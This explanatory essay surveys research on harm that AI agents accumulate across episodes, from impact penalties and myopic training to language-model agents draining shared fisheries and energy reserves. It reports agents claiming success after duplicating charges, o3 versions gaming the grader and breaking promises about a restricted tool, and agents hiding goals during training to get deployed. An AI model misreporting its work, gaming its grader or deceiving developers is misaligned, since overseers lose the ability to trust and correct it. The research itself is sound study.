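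Suppose the future task is to water a field that needs 400,000 liters from the tank. The first 915 episodes leave enough water, so they lose none of the bonus. The 916th episode brings the tank below 400,000 liters and loses the whole bonus for that task. If the baseline restarts with each episode, later episodes lose nothing, because watering the field is now impossible by default. A large set of future tasks with different water needs would spread the loss more evenly. But any measure based on what remains possible can stay close to zero for a long time while a large stock shrinks.

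### Many AIs with a low impact each

The cases so far involve one agent doing damage over many episodes. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of low-impact AIs might also have a large combined impact through their individual decisions.

Their own penalty shows how this could happen. One version describes the world through billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of readings. The AI's own electricity use can't be one of the measurements, since any working AI would change it. They say the whole county's electricity use could be one if the AI's share is likely to be "lost in the noise."

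Suppose the county's daily electricity use follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 megawatt-hours, and one AI uses 1 megawatt-hour a day. Turning it on changes the probability of any range of readings by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Turning on 1,000 such AIs can change it by about 99 points. Each AI's own penalty is still based on 0.2 points, even if the comparison world includes the other 999, so a measurement that lets one AI operate also lets all 1,000 operate. Armstrong and Levinstein were explaining which measurements would let an AI work at all, and weren't claiming that small uses of electricity are harmless in total.

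Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the other AIs exist and to what they produce. This should block a plan that works only if other AIs do their part, since an indifferent AI gains nothing from their help. But it doesn't block all joint effects, and they describe how to get a large effect from two AIs that ignore each other. In their example, an asteroid is approaching, and one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser while the other supplies the vertical one. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own output would hardly matter, but the two outputs together aim the laser correctly and the asteroid is deflected.

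Indifference helps even less with harm that merely adds up, because such harm requires no coordination. At the lake, an AI that treats the other 1,999 discharges as nonexistent finds that its own does almost no damage, so it rinses. If it took them into account, it would find that its discharge does more damage than the rinsing is worth, and it would leave the line off. If the AIs decided one after another and were each penalized for the damage they added to the actual lake, they would stop after 750 discharges, which gives the best possible net result. Difference rewards build on this idea. Indifference makes accumulating harm worse because it removes the information that would have stopped the AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch for a particular issue.

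In a later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) classify side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency. Accumulation is missing here too, and frequency covers only how often an effect occurs. They note that existing work dealt with the side effects of a single agent, and they leave open how to identify which of several agents caused a harm.

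### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents measure specific kinds of damage instead of a general distance from a baseline. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied duplicate actions, such as charging a customer twice. This can happen when an agent sends a request, gets an error, and can't tell whether the charge went through. Li introduced faults like this into simulated services and ran 25,930 episodes with nine models.

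The strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes when a quick check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they duplicated an action, so their reports would be a poor basis for a penalty.

Li's scoring avoids one of the problems with baselines. It uses a ledger of every action that took effect, so a double charge counts even if the agent later refunds it, whereas a penalty that compared only the final account balances would be zero. But even an accurate penalty for duplicates couldn't train all of them away, because Li proves that when a request may arrive arbitrarily late, no agent that relies on checking can both always finish the task and never duplicate an action. Changing the services so that every request could carry a label that let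 the service recognize a repeat reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of episodes. Li's simulated services reset after each episode, so the experiment doesn't show how duplicates build up.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did let the environment persist. It gave 15 coding agents 36 programming problems, each divided into stages that add new requirements. At every stage the agent has no memory of the previous conversation but must extend the code it left behind, so each stage is in effect a new episode in the same environment. One of the paper's measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Higher erosion makes the program harder to change.

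Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Some deterioration is normal as software grows, but the agents' code eroded about five times as fast per stage as code in 473 human-written projects did between revisions. These agents worked without an impact penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped. When Orlanski and colleagues instructed the agents to write better code, they started with up to a third less redundant code, but quality declined as fast as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before it could easily accept a change of that size every time.

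## Does an agent trained on one episode at a time care what it leaves for the next?

The coding agents in SlopCodeBench often left a slightly worse program for the next stage, when they would have no memory of writing it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay about short-sighted agents, reduces this kind of choice to a single button. Pressing the button gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. Not pressing it has no effect.

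Suppose the agent presses in each of 1,000 episodes. It gains 1,000 points and loses 9,990, since no press comes before the first episode, for a total of −8,990, compared with 0 if it never pressed. Yet within any single episode, pressing earns one more point than not pressing, because the agent can't change what it did in the episode before.

### The case for an agent that presses

The essay favors agents that reliably press, because it treats deception as giving up reward now for more reward later. A model with goals its developers would object to might behave well during training so that they deploy it. An agent that never gives up anything now for a later gain has no such reason to hide its goals.

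The same trait makes an agent careless about harm that builds up. If it gives no weight to later episodes, it will take any small gain when the resulting harm falls in those episodes.

Both arguments have a weak premise. The safety argument covers only deception that benefits the agent later, so it doesn't apply to an agent that lies in today's report to raise today's score. It also assumes that an agent trained on short episodes will reason short-sightedly. The essay distinguishes myopic training, which ignores later consequences, from myopic cognition, in which the agent's own reasoning ignores them, and warns that the training may not produce the cognition.

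The argument about accumulation depends on the loss falling outside the episode. If the developer moves the 10-point loss into the episode in which the agent presses the button, pressing is worth −9, and even a completely short-sighted agent will refrain. According to the essay, an agent could also be perfectly myopic and have "do not press the button" as its goal. A short-sighted agent can therefore still show restraint, and training methods such as MONA, which adds an overseer's judgment of later consequences to the immediate reward, depend on this. But someone has to foresee the harm and put a number on it. If nobody foresees it, the outcome depends on what the agent does when later harm doesn't reduce its reward.

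### Playing against a past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what learning algorithms do in a situation much like the button. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In their version the agent's opponent is itself, one round earlier. The rewards are:

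| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 away from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent doesn't observe its previous action. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round's reward should count and each round is its own episode.

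Krueger and colleagues wanted the agent to defect, for a reason close to the essay's. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its readers easier to predict. Changing the readers raises the score only later, so an algorithm that ignores later rewards shouldn't learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists in the environment but the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it.

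Agents trained with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from the rewards, learned to defect and almost never acted on the incentive to benefit the next round.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though they kept the rewards and the discount factor the same. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated.

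Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is that selection acts over a longer period than the reward does. A learner that cooperates in the second-to-last round before a replacement does better in the last round, so it is more likely to survive. To test this, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized the total reward of the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one.

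The other mechanism is correlation between a learner's past and present actions. Population-based training produced cooperation even with replacement after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so it usually gets 0, while a habitual defector usually gets −0.5. Selection can therefore favor cooperators, even though cooperating never raises the current reward.

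Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, showed the same effect without any selection among learners. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so when it defects for a while, it keeps getting −0.5, and its estimate for defecting falls until cooperating looks about as good. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% in three of five runs.

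That result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 agents mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues had also set up the start of training to favor cooperation. They gave the agents an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and treated the first round as if it followed cooperation. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect.

A developer who compares several versions of an agent over a month of real use and keeps the best one is running something like population-based training by hand. This could favor versions that leave things in good order, but only if each version has to work in the conditions it created. If all the versions share one environment, such as a lake, they all work with the same polluted water. Selection then favors a careless version over a careful one, because the careful one gave up some reward to keep the water clean and gained no advantage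 over its rivals.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to keep the incentive hidden. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move each learner to a different copy during training. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that replaces it, possibly a rival.

In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no agent cooperated most of the time.

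Context swapping did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Context swapping made no significant difference to this drift. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit such an environment because the copies diverge, and what works for one audience may not work for another. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning.

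Context swapping would be counterproductive for reducing cumulative harm, even where it works, because it removes the reward for leaving an environment in good condition. Ordinary deployment can have the same effect, since an instance that takes its next job from a shared queue may never return to the disk it filled or the program it complicated.

### Indifference and protection

Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, because it doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them either. Krueger and colleagues often prefer an agent that is indifferent in this way, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments, and an agent with a reason to preserve preferences might try to stop that.

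A lake is different, because people do want someone to preserve it. Suppose the anglers' complaints slow down the factory, and killing the fish this year would end the complaints next year. Myopic training removes that reason for polluting, but the agent still discharges waste from rinsing, because rinsing earns reward now. An indifferent agent avoids damage only when doing so leaves its reward unchanged or raises it. If it can save one second per episode by skipping a filter, and speed affects its score, it will skip the filter every time.

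An agent with a reason to preserve the lake may interfere with others to do so, as with the sushi on the conveyor belt. Penalizing the agent only for its own discharges gives it a reason to use the filter but not to sabotage its neighbors.

### Copies that reason alike

A short-sighted agent might still refrain from pressing the button if it believes that its predecessor reasoned the same way. Such superrational reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents. Let c be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice. The expected scores are

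press: 1 − 10c

refrain: −10 × (1 − c)

An agent that cares only about its own episode still does better by refraining when c, the probability that its predecessor made the same choice, is above 0.55, only slightly better than even odds.

This reasoning is controversial. It holds under evidential decision theory, because refraining is evidence that the predecessor also refrained, which benefits the agent. Causal decision theorists reject it because the predecessor's choice is already fixed and pressing adds a point either way.

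Some language models do reason like this when someone tells them how similar another player is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a stated similarity score between 0% and 100%. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at 100%.

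The models didn't need good evidence of similarity. Three of them also cooperated after hearing that a score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise. Cooperation also became much harder to get with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues prove that when agents reason this way, a stable outcome can fall short of the best common choice by at most

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

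where R is the gap between an agent's best and worst possible payoffs, b is the similarity between any two agents, and n is the number of agents. For two agents that are 99% similar, the shortfall is at most 1% of R. For 1,000 such agents, the limit is more than 99.99% of R, so in general it guarantees almost nothing. Real groups may do better than the guarantee, but a lake or a crowded inbox involves many agents rather than two.

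Training may also remove this kind of restraint. In the button game, policy-gradient training compares the rewards of pressing and refraining within an episode, and pressing always earns one more point. For similar reasons, a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects agents trained together in prisoner's dilemmas to learn to defect, but adds that selection among whole policies, as in population-based training, might produce cooperation instead.

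A more basic limit is that superrational reasoning helps only those who are part of the implicit deal. Pressing the button harms another episode of the same agent, which can show restraint too. The fish in the lake have nothing to offer in return, and neither does the small retailer whose website serves 80 million page loads a day. If the copies consider only their own rewards, they may all conclude that they do best when they all pollute. The models' written reasoning in Kundu and colleagues' tests fits this worry. The models treated maximizing their own payoff as an important consideration throughout and rarely mentioned the welfare of the group.

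### Not knowing which episode it is

*Open Problems with Myopia* also considers a button that gives 1 point now and takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth timestep. An agent that doesn't know its own position has to allow for the possibility that it is one of those agents. If p is the probability that it is, pressing is worth

1 − 10p

and a purely selfish agent refrains when p is above 10%.

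The essay gives a second example with two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Suppose the game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, so that Alice gets the result of Bob's choice and Bob gets the result of hers. When one cooperates and the other defects, each then expects 0.5 points. Cooperating is now better for Alice whatever Bob does, since she expects 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

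An agent can easily lose this uncertainty, since a date, a log file or the water level in the tank may give it a good idea of whether it comes early or late. An agent that learns only from its rewards would also need training episodes after the thousandth timestep, because earlier ones give it only the extra point. Like superrational reasoning, this route also works only if the loss reduces the agent's own reward.

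Even when it works, it produces crude restraint. Suppose each rinsing episode at the lake really did bear the loss from the extra damage it caused, and an agent didn't know which of the 2,000 episodes it was in. If it assumed all the others would go ahead, it would expect an average loss of 2 against a benefit of 1.5, so it would never rinse. That would prevent the damage but also give up the first 750 episodes, which are worth running.

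Safety researchers may want to prevent both superrational reasoning and uncertainty about the timestep. The essay lists them as problems because each could also lead a myopic agent to deceive its developers. It proposes a deliberately "dumb" decision theory as a possible remedy. Agents using it would always defect against their own copies and never wonder which timestep they are in, so they would press the button every time.

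### Values that outlast the episode

An agent might also leave things in good order because it has learned to care about them, just as Carlsmith's coin collector could learn to want coins even after its ten minutes end. A language model might learn to clean up after itself from the text it was trained to imitate, and keep doing so as long as this doesn't reduce its reward.

A model's behavior within one conversation is weak evidence of such values. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models playing a range of games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through the ninth round and defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer respond. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds would have expected it to keep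 cooperating. The last round is the closest match to the situation of an agent about to leave a shared resource behind, and some models cooperated there too. But the other player still gained or lost from that choice within the game, so this doesn't show how the models would treat someone in a later episode.

Reinforcement learning may weaken values that don't affect the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite messages. In one copy's documents, the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewards a compact way of writing loops in code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents,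 the preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their response to the other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in two tests of honesty. In one, a model has to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needs that tool to finish its task. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and far more so in the late version than earlier in training. A model like this might protect the lake when it thinks the grader is checking the water, and stop when it thinks the grader isn't.

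This may not be true of reinforcement learning in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the results don't contradict each other. Both experiments concern the grader of the current task, and neither tested whether a model would give up reward now to improve the outcome of a later episode.

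In February 2026, Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, an essay on what AIs that pursue reward might do when the incentive is further away. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* widens the category to AIs that seek influence over how the deployed model behaves, or something that leads closely to it. Such an AI could have a reason to look beyond the episode, since deployment comes later, but it would do so for its own influence rather than for the state it leaves behind.

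Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that these systems might respond to remote incentives, which someone could offer without infiltrating the AI project. It may also take little to satisfy them, so other people or AIs could easily win them over. If that is right, a credible promise of later reward could persuade such an agent to keep a lake clean. This would work only while the agent believed the promise and nobody made it a better offer to pollute.

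## Do groups of AI agents use up a resource they share?

Most of the experiments described so far had one agent or two players, but a lake or a well may have many users. Researchers have also put groups of AI agents in charge of a shared stock to see whether it lasts. In most of these studies the stock regrows, as a fish population does, so the agents can take a limited amount without depleting it.

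### How much a renewable stock can yield

Suppose a lake can support at most K tons of fish. A common model of regrowth is the logistic rule:

growth in a year = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the stock at the start of the year, and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, and slow again when the lake is nearly full and the fish compete for food. It is zero at S = 0 and at S = K. The curve between those points is a symmetric parabola, so it peaks halfway, at S = K/2, where growth is

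r × K/2 × (1 − 1/2) = rK/4

This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch people can take every year without shrinking the stock. With K at 100 tons and r at 0.4, it is 10 tons.

| Fish at the start of the year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|
| 10 tons | 3.6 tons |
| 20 tons | 6.4 tons |
| 50 tons | 10 tons |
| 80 tons | 6.4 tons |
| 90 tons | 3.6 tons |

If people start with 50 tons of fish and take 10 a year, the stock stays at 50. If they take 11, it falls to 39 tons after 10 years and 9 tons after 20, and the fish run out in year 22. The decline speeds up because below 50 tons, every ton taken also reduces later growth. Taking one ton from a stock of 20 lowers the next year's growth by about a quarter of a ton, while taking one ton from a stock of 80 raises it by about the same amount. A per-episode penalty on tons caught would be the same for both catches.

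### Open access

Under open access, nobody owns or regulates a resource, so anyone may take from it whenever doing so is profitable. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the economist H. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that competition under open access destroys the surplus a fishery could have produced.

Suppose each boat on the same lake catches 1% of the stock per year and costs the equivalent of 0.2 tons of fish a year to run. With 16 boats, the stock settles at 60 tons. The boats catch 9.6 tons a year and cost the equivalent of 3.2 tons to run, which leaves a surplus of 6.4 tons, the most that any number of boats can produce. A seventeenth boat would catch 0.575 tons, for a profit of 0.375 tons, so somebody launches it. The other 16 boats then catch 0.4 tons less in total, which is more than the new boat's profit.

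Boats keep arriving until the stock is down to 20 tons and each boat only just covers its costs. By then there are twice as many boats, 32, and they catch a third less fish, 6.4 tons a year. Their costs are also 6.4, so no surplus is left.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this outcome famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that it is not inevitable. Communities have sustained shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems by monitoring one another's use, punishing violations with graduated penalties, and making rules at several levels, rather than relying on individual restraint alone. A group of AI agents that can't talk or make rules is more like Gordon's boats.

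### GovSim and its successors

Turner argued in 1993 that separate programs sharing a limited resource could reproduce the tragedy of the commons, and in 2017 Pérolat and colleagues modeled it with agents that learned to harvest a common pool by reinforcement learning. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which the agents are language models. In a typical version, five agents harvest for up to 12 rounds from a pool that represents fish, pasture or clean water. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the pool's capacity, so together they can safely take half of a full pool every round. According to Borah's summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the pool, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

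The result depends heavily on the prompt. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, that could not communicate. With an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, the pool lasted on average 26.5% of the 12 rounds, or about three rounds. When the prompt also told agents to predict one another, that average ranged from 16.4% to 46.5%, depending on the method. An agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first.

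In their own prompt, Yuan and colleagues tell each agent to work out whether the group has to divide the resource, and then to take the share that goes with its label, A0 to A4. With this prompt, the pool lasted 85.2% of the rounds. The model was the same throughout, so a single GovSim score doesn't measure a fixed tendency of the model to overuse shared resources.

Training can also produce restraint. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) changed Q-learning so that an agent updates its estimate of an action's value only after rounds in which every agent did the same thing. Each agent therefore learns the value of an action when everyone takes it, without learning that it could gain by taking more than the others. Groups of up to 200 such agents sustained the GovSim fishery with equal catches, while the other algorithms tested did worse.

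This builds superrational reasoning into the learning rule. The approach depends on every agent following the rule, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that defects could exploit the rest. Large groups also need to coordinate their random exploration, because 200 agents exploring independently would almost never all choose the same action. The training counts rewards from later rounds, so these agents do learn from the condition they leave the fishery in.

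### Four copies and one energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested how scarce a resource has to be before a group overuses it. Each run had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3), and each copy managed a small electricity user with its own battery. Every user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needed 10 at night, so the four together were 11 kWh short each night. They could draw on a shared reserve that held up to 60 kWh, started half full, and regrew by the logistic rule. If the reserve fell short, they had to buy expensive energy from the grid.

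The researchers told each agent to maintain its own service throughout the run. They explained that the reserve was finite and heavy use would reduce its future capacity for all agents, but didn't ask any agent to protect it. An agent could reduce its use by switching off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

The main comparison varied only the regrowth rate. The last three columns of the table below show how far the reserve was below its most productive level, averaged over all rounds and ten runs. Rounds in which the reserve was at or above that level count as zero.

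| Demand divided by peak regrowth | Peak regrowth per round | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 1.2 | 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could regrow as fast as they needed energy. Once it couldn't, all three models overdrew it. At the higher scarcity level, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth. That is close to their entire net demand, so on average they requested about as much as they would have with no restraint. The 1.21 figure doesn't subtract the energy some agents put into the reserve. The average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. In 29 of the 30 runs, the reserve ended a night essentially empty, on average between rounds 14 and 20, depending on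 the model.

Rounds 13 to 24 accounted for 93% to 99% of the fallback energy. A developer who scored these agents in 12-round episodes, each starting with a half-full reserve, would have missed nearly all of it. Even over the full run, fallback energy was only about 2% to 4% of the agents' total demand, partly because the runs ended soon after the reserve emptied, and an empty reserve doesn't regrow.

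### Was the depletion avoidable?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks under the same physical rules. In the planner benchmark, one decision maker chooses a single policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. In the open-access benchmark, each user chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both use a discount factor to set how much weight future service gets.

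The planner kept the reserve at or above its most productive level in all four conditions, so the agents could have avoided depletion. At the higher scarcity level, each agent needed to cut its electricity use by only about half a kilowatt-hour per night.

Open access also preserved the reserve when the discount factor was 0.95, which makes service ten rounds away count about 60% as much as service now. Each user held back because they expected to need the reserve later. At a discount factor of 0.90, which lowers that weight to about 35%, open access depleted the reserve, with shortfalls of 35.6% and 58.2% at the two levels of scarcity, almost the same as Grok's. The groups behaved like self-interested users who also gave too little weight to the future, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion.

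Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern, so the match doesn't show that the models discount the future internally. The benchmarks are also approximate because they consider only policies that use fixed fractions throughout.

The experiment's design may also have contributed. Agents saw the reserve's current level but no record of earlier levels, so they couldn't see that it was falling. As in the irrigation example, each decision started from the level that earlier decisions had left. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

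### Larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and then turn each strategy into code, which takes much less compute to run than a language model. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under instructions to be collective, altruistic or similar, and 512 under instructions to be selfish or similar.

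In one of the games, n players share a stock. In each of 20 rounds, each player takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of it. If everyone takes the smaller share, half the stock remains and it grows back to its full size. If everyone takes the larger share, the stock is gone after one round.

A player who takes the larger share doubles its catch for that round, whatever the group's size, but does less damage to the stock in a larger group. If the other players hold back, it leaves a full stock about 16% smaller in the next round in a group of four, but less than 1% smaller in a group of 64.

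Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. They scored the outcome from 0%, the lowest total the players could earn, to 100%, the highest. With groups of four, the population scored 91%, and 56% of users ended up with a collective attitude. With groups of 64, it scored 15%, and 19% of users ended up with that attitude.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective agents, and those groups earn more than the others. Krueger and colleagues' population-based training favored cooperation for a similar reason. In a group of 64, restrained agents almost always share the stock with others that use up what they save.

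The simulation isn't a forecast, because real users don't switch assistants so freely and the results depend on how strongly users favor higher earnings. Larger groups carried more risk under the other settings too, though. Still, copying whatever earned more was enough to eliminate most instructions to be considerate. Giving every agent good instructions didn't always work either. When all 64 agents used Gemini's collective strategies, they reached only about 50%.

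Willis and colleagues also cite a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists other resources that agents could exhaust the same way, including shared credit for an online service, water in a reservoir and capacity on a transmission line. It warns that agents that limit their own use of such a resource quickly lose out to agents that don't, and recommends restrictions that apply to all agents.

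### Agents that write their own rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents something closer to the institutions Ostrom studied. Five copies of a model share the GovSim fishery, and each needs 7 tons of fish per round. An agent that can't cover this from its catch and savings starves and leaves the game. The agents can discuss and write laws as short programs, which take effect if a majority approves. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, redistribute savings or expel members. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times per condition.

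When the lake could hold 100 tons, the agents needed 35 tons per round and could safely take 50. All 12 rounds passed without anyone starving in 52.5% of groups without laws and 75% of groups with them. This is weak evidence that laws helped, because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). Groups took more than the sustainable catch about as often with laws (19.8% of rounds) as without them (20.8%).

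In the harshest condition, the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, so the sustainable catch was 28 tons. None of the groups without laws and only 2.5% of those with laws reached the end without starvation. A group could have saved itself by expelling a member early, and agents often proposed this. But across all conditions, voters passed only 1.6% of expulsion laws when a preview named the agents the law would expel.

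In a controlled test, Rehm showed voting agents versions of one law that differed in when an expulsion would happen. The agents approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named someone to expel immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. They were more willing to approve a harm that hadn't yet reached anyone in particular, which is often true of harm that builds up across episodes.

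Two changes each raised survival in the harshest condition from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was a common treasury that started with 100 units, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing it out. The other was extended reasoning, but all eleven groups that succeeded with it reduced their membership. Rules the agents made themselves did little when there wasn't enough fish to go around.

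### Stronger models and the last round

Most of the models in these experiments are small, inexpensive versions. Borah tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, in a game where four agents share a pool worth up to $120 for 12 rounds. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going in all five of their runs.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the game makes restraint easy. An agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes $3 therefore loses 0.75 points in the same round, for a net gain of only 0.25. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini also kept the pool going in every run.

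Borah then made one agent a king, who moves last and may take everything that remains. With a king, the pool collapsed in all of GPT-5's runs, after 3.8 rounds on average, and survived in 40% of o3's. GPT-4o-mini's pool collapsed after one round with a king, even though the model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions. This suggests that being able to work out a sustainable amount isn't enough to preserve a resource. GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

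In these games, the agents that drain the pool are also the ones that run short later, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back. None of the games includes an agent whose episode ends before the damage appears. In the energy benchmarks, open access depleted the reserve when later service counted for less. If later service counted for nothing, a selfish user would have no reason to leave anything in the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that myopic training could cause the same problem in a population of agents.

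The games also tell each agent how large the stock is, which an agent loading pages from a retailer's website wouldn't normally know. The players bear the losses in the games, whereas the retailer would bear them in the website case. Most of these studies used language models without training them on the game's rewards. An agent trained for higher scores might show less restraint than these models did, or more if the training penalized depletion.

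As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the last round is most like a short episode. Borah's agents know how many rounds remain. In runs that GPT-4o and o3 completed with a king, the king took very little at first and a large share only in the final round. In Willis and colleagues' game, the highest possible total requires everyone to hold back for 19 rounds and take everything in the twentieth. This does no harm because the game ends there. An agent that does one job and leaves is always in its last round, but other agents will use the shared resource after it.

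## What happens when AI makes messages, applications and requests almost free to send?

The agents in the fishery and energy games drained a stock that they needed themselves. An agent that files an application or reports a bug instead uses up other people's limited working hours, because somebody has to read what it sends.

The effort of writing used to limit how many messages, applications and requests people sent. Großmann notes that AI has greatly reduced this effort. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an implicit filter that keeps submissions within what human staff can read. Without this filter, each sender does better by submitting more, and the channel gets slower for everyone, even if every submission is proper.

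Requests can overwhelm a public office even without AI. After the 2020 presidential election, activists sent American election offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. That campaign needed many coordinated people, but one person with a language model can now produce large numbers of distinct, plausible submissions.

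### A queue near its limit

Suppose a benefits office can decide ten applications a day on average. The undecided applications are a stock, but unlike the pond, which clears a tenth of its waste each day, the office doesn't work faster when more applications are waiting.

If applications arrive at random at an average rate of a per day, and the office can decide c per day, the simplest textbook model of a queue gives an average time from arrival to decision of

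1 / (c − a) days

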